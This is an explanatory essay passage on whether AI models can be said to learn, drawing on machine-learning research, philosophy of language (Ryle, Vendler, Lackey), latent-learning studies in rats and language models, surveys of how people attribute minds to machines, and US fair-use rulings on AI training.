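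Researchers have also developed methods that change weights while a model is in use. Hou and colleagues describe one called TTRL, in which a model answers the same question many times and its weights are adjusted to make the most common answer more likely. This can work without an answer key, but it also reinforces any mistake the model makes most of the time. Another method, TTT-LM, sets aside a small group of weights that change as the model reads a text, so that they carry a compressed version of what came earlier. These weights return to their starting values for the next text, so a change in weights can be shorter-lived than a line saved in a file.

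### Catastrophic forgetting

Companies don't leave training switched on, partly because new training can destroy the results of old training. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, such as 1 + 6 and 6 + 1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. Within five rounds, its score on the ones fell from 100 per cent to about 20 per cent, and after another five it got almost none of them right.

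A child who moves on to adding twos can still add ones. The network lost that ability because it used the same weights for every sum. The second round of training corrected only errors on the twos, so nothing prevented it from changing weights needed for adding ones.

Large language models have a milder version of this problem. Hou and colleagues report a study in which Luo and others trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on one new set of tasks after another. As the training went on, the models got worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and questions about particular subjects. The larger models in this range declined more.

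The simplest remedy for forgetting is to keep training on the old material. Ibrahim and others trained models of up to 10 billion weights on new collections of text, mixing in a small amount of the original text and adjusting how much the weights changed at each step, and the models lost almost nothing. Shenfeld and others found that models also forget less when they learn from rewards for their own attempts than when they learn to copy answers from elsewhere, because learning from rewards tends to settle on solutions close to what the model already does.

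Some of what looks like forgetting is only a failure of recall. According to Hou and colleagues, Zheng and others found that part of the loss after new training is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the old task. Such a model has not forgotten what it learned, just as Ben has not forgotten his neighbour's name if it comes back to him on the stairs.

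## Whether learning requires agency

A model that still has its old knowledge but has stopped applying it lacks one part of agency, putting what one has learned to use. Agency also includes intending to learn and taking an active part, for instance by paying attention, practising or looking things up. Someone who signs up for a swimming course, practises for ten weeks and then swims across a lake does all three. But a child can pick up a song from a neighbour's radio without intending to learn it or taking any active part, and may still sing it all summer.

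### Learning without trying

Learning doesn't require an intention to learn, since "She learned the song without trying" is an ordinary remark. "He learned the song although he was trying not to" also makes sense, and describes a character in one of Wang and Frye's stories for children. People seldom intend to learn bad news. Ana can learn that somebody has stolen her bicycle without ever having wondered whether anyone had.

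Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is more demanding, and separates learning something from merely picking it up. People who automatically say "Tweedledee" on hearing "Tweedledum" have picked up a trick, but Ryle thought they would hardly claim to have learned it, since they didn't try to make it stick and don't ordinarily use it. He called picking things up by rote without trying the "vanishing-point of learning".

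Ordinary usage gives this some support. "The actor learned a Glasgow accent" suggests work, while "The actor picked up a Glasgow accent" suggests that it happened without effort. But a speaker can cancel the suggestion of work by adding "without trying, just by living there". Toddlers also learn their first language without trying to retain it, and nobody calls that a mere trick. Ryle's other reason, that people have no use for "Tweedledee", probably explains the example better.

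Learning doesn't require the learner to do much, either. "Ben learned the jingle, but all he did was sit in a room with the radio on" makes sense. "Ana learned to swim, but she never practised" is harder to believe, but that is because of how people become swimmers, not because of what "learn" means.

Activity can still be an important cause of learning. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and a system of bars carried the other along in a gondola, so that both saw much the same things. The walkers later put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The passengers did neither until they had spent time moving about freely. Similarly, Horridge's cockroaches that controlled their own shocks learned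 more than their partners. It took experiments to establish these results, because the meaning of "learn" does not rule out a passenger that learns as much as a walker.

The test shows that learning to do something requires being able to do it at some point, but not actually doing it afterwards. "She learned to tie a bowline, but she has never tied one since" makes sense, while "She learned to tie a bowline, but at no point could she have tied one" is a contradiction. Learning a fact requires less. A man who can't move or speak after a stroke may hear that his daughter has had a baby. If he understood, he learned that he was a grandfather, even though he can't act on the news.

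Ryle wrote that learning is "becoming capable of doing some correct or suitable thing" in situations of a general kind. A child who can recite the multiplication tables only from beginning to end has only begun to learn them. To have learned them properly, the child must also be able to answer questions out of order and work out, for example, how many toes six people have. Ryle's account works well for multiplication but less well for the singer's Finnish poem, since learning a poem by heart prepares people to do little besides recite it.

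### Verbs for trying and verbs for succeeding

"Learn" might still name something that people do, even if they can do it without trying. Ryle's book offers a way to check, by contrasting task verbs, such as "hunt", "treat", "travel" and "look", with achievement verbs, such as "find", "cure", "arrive" and "see". When we use an achievement verb, we say that something is the case beyond what the person did. A doctor has cured a patient only if the patient is well again, and a runner has won only if the rivals reach the tape later. Someone who hunts for a thimble and finds it has done one thing, with a certain result.

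Success can come by luck, as when a random jolt repairs a clock, or without any attempt, as when people find things they weren't looking for. If "learn" is an achievement verb like "find", it isn't strange to say that someone learned something without trying.

"Learn that" fits this description well. Ryle observed that a doctor can treat a patient assiduously but can't cure one assiduously. Similarly, Ana can carefully read a notice saying that the bridge is shut, but she can't carefully learn that it is shut. "Learn" can take such adverbs when its object is a skill or a text, as when an actor carefully learns her lines. "Ana is learning German" doesn't imply that she will ever speak it, whereas "Ana learned German" implies that she succeeded. Some philosophers of education have concluded that "learn" has both a task sense and an achievement sense.

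However, "is learning" doesn't show that anyone is trying. "The lake is freezing" also reports something in progress, and a toddler who is learning to talk hasn't taken on a task. In "Verbs and Times" (1957), the philosopher Zeno Vendler described a class of verb phrases for processes that lead to a definite end, so that it makes sense to ask how long they took. He called them accomplishments, but the examples include growing up and recovering from an illness as well as building a house. "Learn German" and "learn the song" belong in this class. English has other verbs for the trying, such as "study" and "practise". "She studied German all year and learned none" is easy to understand, while "She studied German without trying to learn anything" needs some explanation.

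"Learn that" refers to a success, while "learn" with a skill or a text refers to a process together with the success that completes it. Neither use requires the learner to learn on purpose.

Conclusions like these rest on judgements about what people can and can't say, and Ryle's judgements were not always reliable. He held that "carefully" can't go with "repair" or "buy", but "She repaired the clock carefully" is good English. *Philosophical Analysis and Structural Linguistics* (1962), which examines Ryle's argument, points out that a phrase may be unsayable because it is ungrammatical, senseless, contradictory, obviously absurd or rude, and that a philosopher who relies on such phrases must specify which. The contrast between "study" and "learn" is more reliable evidence than the adverbs, because it concerns what follows from a sentence rather than how it sounds.

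### Rats that knew the maze

The classic evidence that an animal can learn something without using it comes from rats. In "Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats" (1930), the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a complicated maze once a day and counted their wrong turns. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on.

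For those ten days, the third group did about as badly as the second. Both groups' errors fell slightly, but they still made many more than the fed rats. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had eaten there all along. The fed rats had needed many runs to get that far, so the third group can't have learned the whole route in one run. The third group had apparently learned much of it during the ten days, when they had no reason to hurry to the end.

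Hugh Blodgett had reported a similar effect in 1929, under the name "latent learning". *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across in a maze. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats rushed to the right place.

Psychologists still disagree about what made the rats learn. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that many drew too strong a conclusion. According to Jensen, the experiments don't show unequivocally that rats can learn without reinforcement, and behaviourist theories can account for the results. For example, a behaviourist might suggest that being let out of the maze was itself a small reward. Even if this objection is right, the rats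 had learned the route before they showed it.

This gap between learning and performance is a problem for Mitchell's formula, which measures learning by performance. If the task is getting through the maze with few wrong turns, the formula implies that the third group had learned very little by the tenth day. A defender can choose another task, such as reaching food that the rat knows is there. The ten days of wandering did improve how well the rats would have done at that task, but nobody had yet given it to them. To cover such cases, the formula has to measure how well a learner *could* perform, much as psychology textbooks count a change in the capacity for behaviour as learning. The same amendment covers the man who can't tell anyone that he is a grandfather.

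### Latent learning in language models

Lampinen and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly fail to learn in this way. Their main example is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "X is Y's son" may be unable to answer the reversed question, "Who is Y's child?" The model can usually answer if the same sentence is in its current input. The researchers explain that training encodes information in a form that suits the task at hand but often does not help with a sufficiently different task later.

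They propose an aid modelled on episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Their test system retrieved relevant training examples and put them back into the model's input, where the model could use them more flexibly. The retrieval was an "oracle", meaning it was set up to find the right examples, so the improvement shows what good retrieval would achieve but not how to build it.

Suppose a model is trained on an invented biography in which Ilse taught Tomas, and it answers "Whom did Ilse teach?" correctly but can't answer "Who taught Tomas?" Saying simply that the model learned that Ilse taught Tomas would be misleading. A pupil with the same gap would seem to have learned only a sentence or an answer. Ryle's requirement that a learner be ready for varied questions is useful here because it makes the failure a limit on what the model learned, not just on how it used what it learned.

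Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. In reward training for mathematics, a model usually writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Xiong and colleagues began with a phase without checking, in which training made all the answers somewhat more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

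During this phase, one model with 8 billion weights raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 9.4 to 22.3 per cent. Training it with rewards afterwards brought the average to 41.3 per cent, compared with 40.6 per cent for training with rewards throughout. Across six models, the two-stage method's best average was between 0.4 and 3.1 percentage points higher than that of training with rewards throughout.

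The models resemble Tolman and Honzik's rats only loosely. The rats' knowledge stayed mostly hidden until the food arrived, but the models' scores rose straight away. The rats also gained information from the maze, whereas unchecked answers provide no information about which of them are right. Xiong and colleagues' mathematical argument for the improvement assumes that the answers the model has begun to favour already tend to be better. The first phase may therefore have made the models more consistent in using abilities they already had.

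### Credit for what one knows

Ryle allowed for successes that come by luck. But many philosophers think that knowledge excludes a certain kind of luck, and some conclude that knowing is the knower's achievement. Lackey, in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007), calls this the Deserving Credit View. On this view, people who know something deserve credit for being right, unlike people who are right merely by luck.

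Ernest Sosa, a defender of this approach, compares knowing to archery. An arrow may hit the target because of the archer's skill, or because one gust of wind blows it off course and a second blows it back. The archer deserves credit only for the first hit. Similarly, a woman who reads the time from a working clock gets it right through her own competence. If the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, she is right by accident, and most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. It would also be odd to say that she *learned* the time from that clock.

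If learning a fact means coming to know it, then on this view everyone who learns a fact has achieved something. In Lackey's counterexample, a man called Morris has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult he sees, who happens to know the city extremely well and tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes it without hesitation. He now knows where the tower is, but the passer-by deserves nearly all the credit.

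Lackey then presents defenders of the view with a dilemma. If the standard for deserving credit is loose enough for Morris to meet, people who are right by accident will meet it too. If it is strict enough to exclude them, it also excludes Morris.

Priest reports that John Greco answers the dilemma by noting that "creditable" can mean either "praiseworthy" or "attributable". Morris did nothing praiseworthy, but his being right may still be attributable to him, because he understood the directions and would presumably have doubted them if they had led into the lake. Priest finds this answer inadequate and proposes a modified one. *John Greco’s The Transmission of Knowledge* (2022) defends the general approach with another reply.

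It makes sense to say "Morris learned where the tower was, but the credit belongs to the passer-by", so learning doesn't require praiseworthy effort. A commuter who can't help hearing a loudspeaker announce that the bridge is shut also learns this without such effort. A more plausible requirement is that the learning be attributable to the learner. Morris and the commuter used their own ability to understand speech, while Ana used no such ability when she got her Italian from a pill. But this is a very thin kind of agency, since even digesting lunch is attributable to the person who ate it and doesn't require trying.

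### The assembly line

Morris at least chose whom to ask. According to Dupoux and colleagues, today's AI models don't choose even their sources. They compare standard machine learning to an assembly line. Engineers and data scientists collect, format and select different kinds of data, use each kind to train a different part or stage of the model, and design a separate measure of success for each. They also fix the order of the stages. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that learning is "outsourced" to human experts and is not an ability of the system itself.

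They contrast this with a toddler who gets a new toy. The child may poke at it at random, watch another child play with it, follow a parent's instructions, or pause and imagine what it could do. Nobody has to schedule these steps. Dupoux and colleagues think current AI lacks three abilities that make this possible: choosing one's own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well one is doing. They propose an architecture with three parts.

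*System A* learns from observation. It builds a model of what it perceives and predicts what will come next, as infants do when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language. Such systems handle large amounts of data well, but they can't select the data they need, and they have difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations.

*System B* learns by acting in pursuit of a goal and adjusting to the results, as children do when they roll, crawl and wobble before they walk. It can discover new solutions, but it often needs a huge number of attempts and a well-defined reward. System A's predictions can help B plan instead of trying everything, and B's actions, such as turning the head, can bring A more useful data.

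*System M* is the controller. It connects and disconnects the other parts in response to a few simple signals, such as uncertainty, prediction error, a face looking at the learner, or low energy, but doesn't process sights or movements itself. It might activate B to explore when A's predictions keep failing, or shut off the senses and replay stored memories, as seems to happen in sleep. Dupoux and colleagues write that people do System M's job in current AI.

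Dupoux and colleagues propose to fix System M's basic rules in advance, as evolution might, and to let Systems A and B learn during the system's "life". An outer process would run many simulated lives and adjust the starting design to produce better ones. People would write only the simulated environments and the measure of a successful life. This would take an enormous amount of computation, because each lifetime of learning gives the outer process just one data point. They call the proposal a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. Their description of current training doesn't depend on that forecast, which is a guess about engineering.

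"Outsourced" is a misleading word for what they describe. A company that outsources its cleaning does no cleaning, but engineers who train a model to translate Icelandic don't learn the language on its behalf. They take over the management of learning by choosing the material, order and tests, much as a strict school does for its pupils, who still learn. The paper's title says that AI systems don't learn, but its argument supports the narrower claim in its conclusion, that they don't learn *autonomously*.

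The comparison with a school is limited because a pupil can daydream, ask a question or decide that the teacher is wrong, while a model in basic training cannot. The model only responds to each example in a way that depends on its current weights. That may be enough to make the learning attributable to the model, but it involves no seeking or trying.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, objects that the proposed architecture might not be autonomous either. Since System M's rules are fixed, the system could switch between ways of learning but couldn't revise its standards for switching. This is a very demanding standard for autonomy. Human infants also seem to have a built-in tendency to look at faces, yet they direct much of their own learning.

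Kalaitzidis's objection to the proposed tests is stronger. Dupoux and colleagues would count how many attempts a system needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to acquire a language, and compare the results with people's. A system could do well on both tests while someone else chose its data and told it when to switch. Kalaitzidis recommends comparing the system with ones under outside control. With a machine, it may be simpler to inspect the design and see what triggers each choice.

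### Machines that choose what to learn from

Some systems already do part of this work. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its own actions, so its choices determine much of its data. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2020, learned to predict how a game would unfold and used these predictions to plan its moves in Go and in video games. Dupoux and colleagues cite it as a successful combination of Systems A and B, though engineers still decided how it learned. In one sense, MuZero took an active part in its learning, unlike a model trained on a fixed text. But when it played to win, learning was a by-product, as it is for a child who plays football only for fun and gets better.

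Other programs select data because of what they can learn from it. In active learning, a program that sorts X-rays might give its answer a probability of 99 per cent for most of them and about 50 per cent for a few, and send only those few to a doctor to label. A "curious" program gets a reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. When Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television showing random pictures in a simulated maze, a curious agent made much slower progress because the screen never became predictable. Seeking surprises usually leads to learning, but it didn't in this case.

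Language models can also run experiments. Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and colleagues described in 2023, used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and operate laboratory equipment. In one test it chose the conditions for a reaction, received the yield from a table of completed experiments, and used it to choose the next conditions. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969 required.

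These systems use what they have found to decide what to try next, which is a substantial part of what people mean by finding something out for oneself. People still set the goal and usually the test. What the systems learn is also stored mainly in the record of results, since neither has to change its language model's weights to improve its next attempt.

If an AI system took over the engineers' work of selecting another model's data and deciding when to stop training, the second model would have a machine as its teacher, but its learning would be no more self-directed than before. The two together might count as one system that directs its own learning, like a person who draws up a study timetable and then follows it. That would depend on whether the system that does the planning is also the one that ends up knowing more.

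## How people apply "learn" to machines

"The assistant has learned my sister's name" sounds natural, but an invented sentence can't show how often people write such things or what they mean by them. Other evidence comes from counts of the verbs writers use with "AI", surveys of what adults and children think machines can do, and lawsuits in which the two sides disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a child.

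### News articles and research papers

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, studied with two colleagues how often journalists describe AI in human terms. They searched a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs, such as "needs", "means", "understands" and "learns". Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, reports that these pairings were rarer than earlier research and opinion pieces had led them to expect.

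However, "AI" and forms of "learn" often occurred together. Mackiewicz points out that some readers will take this to mean that the technology learns as a person could, while others will understand something completely different. Other mental verbs do not necessarily imply a mind either, as "AI needs a lot of electricity" implies no more of one than "The car needs petrol". A computer can count how often two words occur together, but someone has to read the sentences to find out what they mean.

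Another reason "learn" is so common is that "machine learning" is the established name of the technology, so a journalist who needs a verb will naturally choose "learn", whatever they think about minds. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports a similar gap between describing a machine as acting and describing it as having a mind. Of the news articles that focused on language models, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as something that acts, but only 8.8 per cent did so in explicitly mental terms.

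Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, used readers' judgements as well as counts. Their material was 4,340 sentences from 601 summaries of research papers, all from a 2022 conference on computational linguistics, and 49 news articles about language models. Annotators had given each sentence one of three labels:

- *Non-anthropomorphic*: the sentence correctly describes how a model works and doesn't imply human capabilities (77.0 per cent of sentences).
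- *Ambiguous*: the sentence is correct, but a non-expert could take it to mean that the model has human capabilities (19.3 per cent).
- *Explicit*: the sentence clearly and wrongly claims that the model has a human capability (3.7 per cent).

Shardlow and colleagues then combined the second and third labels and calculated how strongly the presence of each word correlated with the combined label. "Learn" had the highest correlation, at 0.170 out of a possible 1, followed by "achieve" at 0.149.

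The correlation of 0.170 is weak partly because "learn" is rare. It appeared in only 82 sentences, while 999 had one of the two human-like labels. Even if all 82 had been among the 999, the correlation would have been only about 0.25. By calculation from the published figures, about 61 of the 82 sentences with "learn" (three in four) had a human-like label, compared with a little over one in five of the other sentences. The share was only about two in five for "learning", which often occurs in fixed names such as "machine learning".

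So the annotators usually thought that "learn" suggested something human, but not necessarily that it was false. By definition, an ambiguous sentence describes the model correctly, and ambiguous sentences outnumbered explicit ones five to one. When Shardlow and colleagues looked for words that distinguished the explicit sentences from the ambiguous ones, the top word was "student", which engineers use for a model trained to imitate another. "Learn" was not among the leading words.

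The labels also depend on what annotators thought a non-expert might conclude, but no non-experts took part. An annotator who already regards learning as a human capability will label sentences containing "learn" accordingly. The correlation is therefore better evidence of how the annotators understood the word than of how it affects the public.

Human-like labels were almost as common in sentences from research summaries (23 per cent) as in those from news articles (about 24 per cent), though explicit claims were more than twice as common in the news (7.3 against 2.9 per cent). In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues found a wider gap when comparing whole texts, with some human-like description in 88 per cent of news articles and 74 per cent of research summaries. But news articles are longer, averaging about 15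 sentences in the 2025 material against six for summaries, so they have more opportunities to include such a description.

### What adults think language models can do

People who think that language models learn, and that learning requires certain capacities, should credit the models with those capacities. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

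The answers fell into three groups. Cognitive capacities, such as remembering, knowing and reasoning, averaged 4.60. Emotional capacities averaged 1.75, and bodily ones, such as feeling tired, averaged 1.12, almost the lowest possible score. The "emotional" group also included having thoughts, intentions, beliefs and free will, and being self-aware.

Chen and colleagues don't discuss learning itself as one of the capacities, but the ratings are still relevant to the five conditions. People gave fairly high ratings to the group that includes remembering and knowing, which are close to memory and comprehension, and low ratings to the groups that include intentions and feelings, which are closer to agency and lived experience. Someone with these views who also says that ChatGPT has learned French probably doesn't mean that it set out to learn French or enjoyed learning it. This is a guess, because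 Chen and colleagues didn't ask the same people whether language models learn.

Before giving their ratings, about three quarters of the participants watched one of three videos, each less than five minutes long. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. The second presented them as tools and gave tips on using them. The third presented them as companions who can show empathy. The other participants watched no video.

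Only the companion video raised the ratings. Its viewers gave an average of 2.76 across all 40 capacities, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher cognitive ratings (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ratings (2.15 against 1.62), but their bodily ratings hardly differed. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned.

The scripts also allow a rough check on the word "learn", because the narrator says in all three that language models "learn via repeated exposure to many examples". People who heard this in the machine or tool video did not attribute more of a mind to the models than people who watched no video did. A listener can apparently accept that a model learns without concluding that it has thoughts or feelings.

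The check is rough because the people who watched nothing may already have believed that language models learn. The machine video's account of word prediction could also have cancelled out any effect of the verb. A proper test would compare two videos that were identical except for that word. Shardlow and colleagues cite an experiment by Inie and others, which found that human-like wording alone did not change how much people trusted an AI system.

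In August 2025, nine months after the first study, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had the same effect as before. Average ratings for the cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, although the models had improved in the meantime. The emotional ratings had barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs may change as they become more familiar with the technology.

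The new participants also answered factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta, which gave some self-contradictory answers. The video they had watched made no clear difference to how often they agreed with Theta overall. But those who saw the machine video agreed with the self-contradictory answers 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent across all the groups. A description of a machine can apparently affect how carefully people read its answers even when the description doesn't change their view of the machine's mind.

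### Children and household devices

Many children now meet talking speakers and self-steering vacuum cleaners while they are still working out what "think" and "know" mean. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed short videos of three devices to 127 American children aged four to eleven. The devices were Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant, in a plain cylindrical speaker), Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) and Nao (a small humanoid robot used mainly in research).

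The researchers asked children whether each device could do things like think, feel pain or get scared. A child who said yes then chose between "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot", which gave a score from 0 to 3. For mental abilities such as thinking, the averages were 0.66 for Roomba, 1.06 for Alexa and 1.19 for Nao. Talking evidently affected these scores more than moving did, since Alexa, a speaker, scored almost as high as Nao, a robot with a face. Nao also scored higher than Roomba for experiences such as pain and hunger (0.83 against 0.35).

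Older children gave all the devices lower scores, by about 0.16 per year of age for mental abilities and about 0.2 for experiences. Children's previous exposure to such technology made no significant difference.

The questionnaire did not cover learning, but children's answers to two other questions show how they adapt familiar words to machines. In one story, someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and it was now doing so. The experimenter asked whether Roomba was doing this on purpose or by accident, and whether it could choose to do something else or had to do this.

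Around 70 per cent of the children said that the device had acted on purpose. Older children were more likely to say so, but less likely to say that it could have chosen otherwise. This combination would be odd in a person, but Flanagan and colleagues suggest that "on purpose" may mean something closer to "by design" when applied to machines. The children did not apply the phrase to everything a device did. When Roomba hurt someone's toe while cleaning, only 3 per cent said that it did so on purpose.

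Children might treat "learn" in the same way. A ten-year-old who says that the vacuum cleaner has learned where the stairs are may mean only that its earlier trips led it to avoid them. A four-year-old who says the same thing may mean that it remembers being frightened. To distinguish these meanings, a researcher would have to ask what each child thinks follows from the sentence, as Flanagan and colleagues did with "on purpose".

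### Whether people mean it literally

Adults also use mental words for things they don't believe have minds. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, give the example of a historian who writes that the Roman Empire feared retaliation from the Germanic tribes. Nobody supposes that the empire itself felt fear. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri, one of the researchers, therefore distinguishes saying that a robot has a mental state from believing it.

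In a pilot study, 66 Swedish speakers chose the statement that best matched their view of today's robots. Forty-seven (71.2 per cent) said that robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, three (4.5 per cent) said that robots have them, and 24.2 per cent didn't know. When the question was whether robots, including future ones, *can* have thoughts and intentions, 51.5 per cent said no and 18.2 per cent said yes.

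Those who said no mostly explained that robots follow programs and lack biology or consciousness. Several allowed that a robot could simulate thinking. The few who said yes tended to reply that it depends on how one defines thinking. The participants then considered 15 statements, such as "Thinking is a biological process", and were asked again whether robots could think in principle. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer. The sample was small and the researchers recruited whoever was convenient, so the percentages are weak evidence about Swedes in general, but they show that "yes" and "no" would have been too few options.

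If one of the 47 people said that their vacuum cleaner had learned the layout of the flat, this could be a figure of speech, like calling an empire frightened. It could also be literally true, because learning a layout doesn't require thoughts and intentions. Thellman and colleagues did not ask about learning, so their figures fit both explanations.

One way to tell figurative uses from literal ones is to ask speakers whether they mean what they said. Someone who says "My car hates the cold" will usually admit that the car doesn't hate anything and just starts badly in winter. Someone who says a robot vacuum cleaner learned the layout of a room can more easily defend the claim. Last month the vacuum bumped into the sofa, and now it steers around the sofa before touching it, because it has stored a map from its earlier trips. The stored map explains how the vacuum learned the layout, so the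 owner has no need to withdraw the claim. Some owners would still say that the machine hasn't "really" learned, but they would need to have something more demanding in mind, and "learned the layout, but has no thoughts" doesn't sound like a contradiction.

*Extraordinary entities* separates two questions that people face when making sense of a robot: what kind of thing it is, and what kinds of causes act on it. People can be confident that a robot is a machine and still explain some of its behaviour by what has happened to it, as they would with an animal. Saying that a robot learns mainly answers the second question, which may be why people hesitate less to say that a robot learns than that it hopes.

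### Fair use and the comparison with students

Since 2023, American authors and publishers have sued many AI companies for training models on their work without permission. The companies usually rely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. A defendant does better on the first factor if the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

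AI companies compare training to human learning because people are allowed to read a book, remember it and write under its influence without paying the author again. If training is like that, the companies argue, it should be just as lawful. Whether anything has learned is not one of the four factors used to decide fair use.

The US Copyright Office rejected this argument in a May 2025 report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the Office thought that some uses of works in training may be fair and others may not. The Office gave two reasons for rejecting the comparison with human learning. The first was that the law doesn't excuse all copying done to learn. A student can't copy every book in a library and defend this as part of an education.

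The Office's second reason concerned memory. It argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, coloured by their personality, history and outlook, while training involves perfect copies and results in a model that can produce work at superhuman speed. This argument relies on retention, and partly on lived experience and a subject with its own history. The Office objected that machines retain too much, not that they retain too little to count as learners.

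This comparison is a little uneven. The perfect copies are the files that a company collects for training. The trained model can reproduce only some of that text word for word, so its weights, like the student's memory, hold an incomplete record of it. It would be fairer to compare the student's memory with the weights, and the student's photocopies with the company's files.

### Bartz and Kadrey

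The following month, two federal judges in California took different views of the comparison. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors had sued the company that makes the Claude models. According to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training the models on their books was fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books.

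Alsup compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He wrote that it would be unthinkable to make people pay each time they recalled a book or drew on it to write something new. He also wrote that a person could memorize the modern classics and imitate a blend of their best writing without breaking the law. His comparison relied on memory and on one half of agency, the use of what one has learned. It didn't require the model to understand the books or to have any experience of reading them. He noted that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies.

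The authors had objected that the models would flood the market with competing works. Alsup answered that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Unlike the comparison with the reader, this one puts the model in the position of the pupils and Anthropic in the position of the school.

Copyright law is concerned with the conduct of the company that trains a model, so a judge can rule for or against the company whether or not the judge thinks the model learns. A student who learns chemistry from a stolen textbook has still learned it, but that doesn't excuse the theft. Copying can also be lawful when nothing is learned. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable, though few people would say that the search index had learned anything from them.

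Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta won, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

Chhabria also called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because teaching children to write doesn't create a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. This objection concerns how much the model can produce, so it would stand even if the model met all five conditions.

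Elsewhere in the ruling, a difference between models and readers helped Meta. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta used their books for the usual purpose, reading. Chhabria replied that a model in training predicts a missing word, adjusts itself according to whether it was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. People don't read books that way, he reasoned, so Meta's purpose was new. This argument comes closest to the condition of lived experience, because it contrasts a calculation with what people do when they read. But Chhabria used the contrast to separate two purposes and did not deny that the model learned. He wrote that the model takes in text to learn statistical patterns.

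### Later rulings

EconoTimes notes that both June rulings dealt with the particular uses and evidence before the court, which left the general question open. The first American appeal on AI training and fair use concerned an older kind of system. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search tool for lawyers using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions in its Westlaw database.

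People described Ross's tool in human terms too. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* includes the phrases "think like a lawyer" and "learn to rank". "Think like a lawyer" is a metaphor that a lawyer could easily dispute. "Learn to rank" is close to a technical term, since "learning to rank" is what engineers call training a program to put the most relevant results first. It's also an ordinary use of "learn to", because the program gets better at an activity.

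Neither description helped Ross. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against the company, finding that its use was not transformative because it was building a competitor to Westlaw. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* calls this the first American decision on fair use and AI training data. The appeals court upheld the result on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

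Commentators disagree about the appeal ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the judges for holding that the headnotes are protected at all. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, welcomes the ruling as a warning to companies whose models generate text. Ross's tool directed lawyers to existing court decisions rather than generating text, so Alsup's comparison with a reader who becomes a writer would have fitted it badly.

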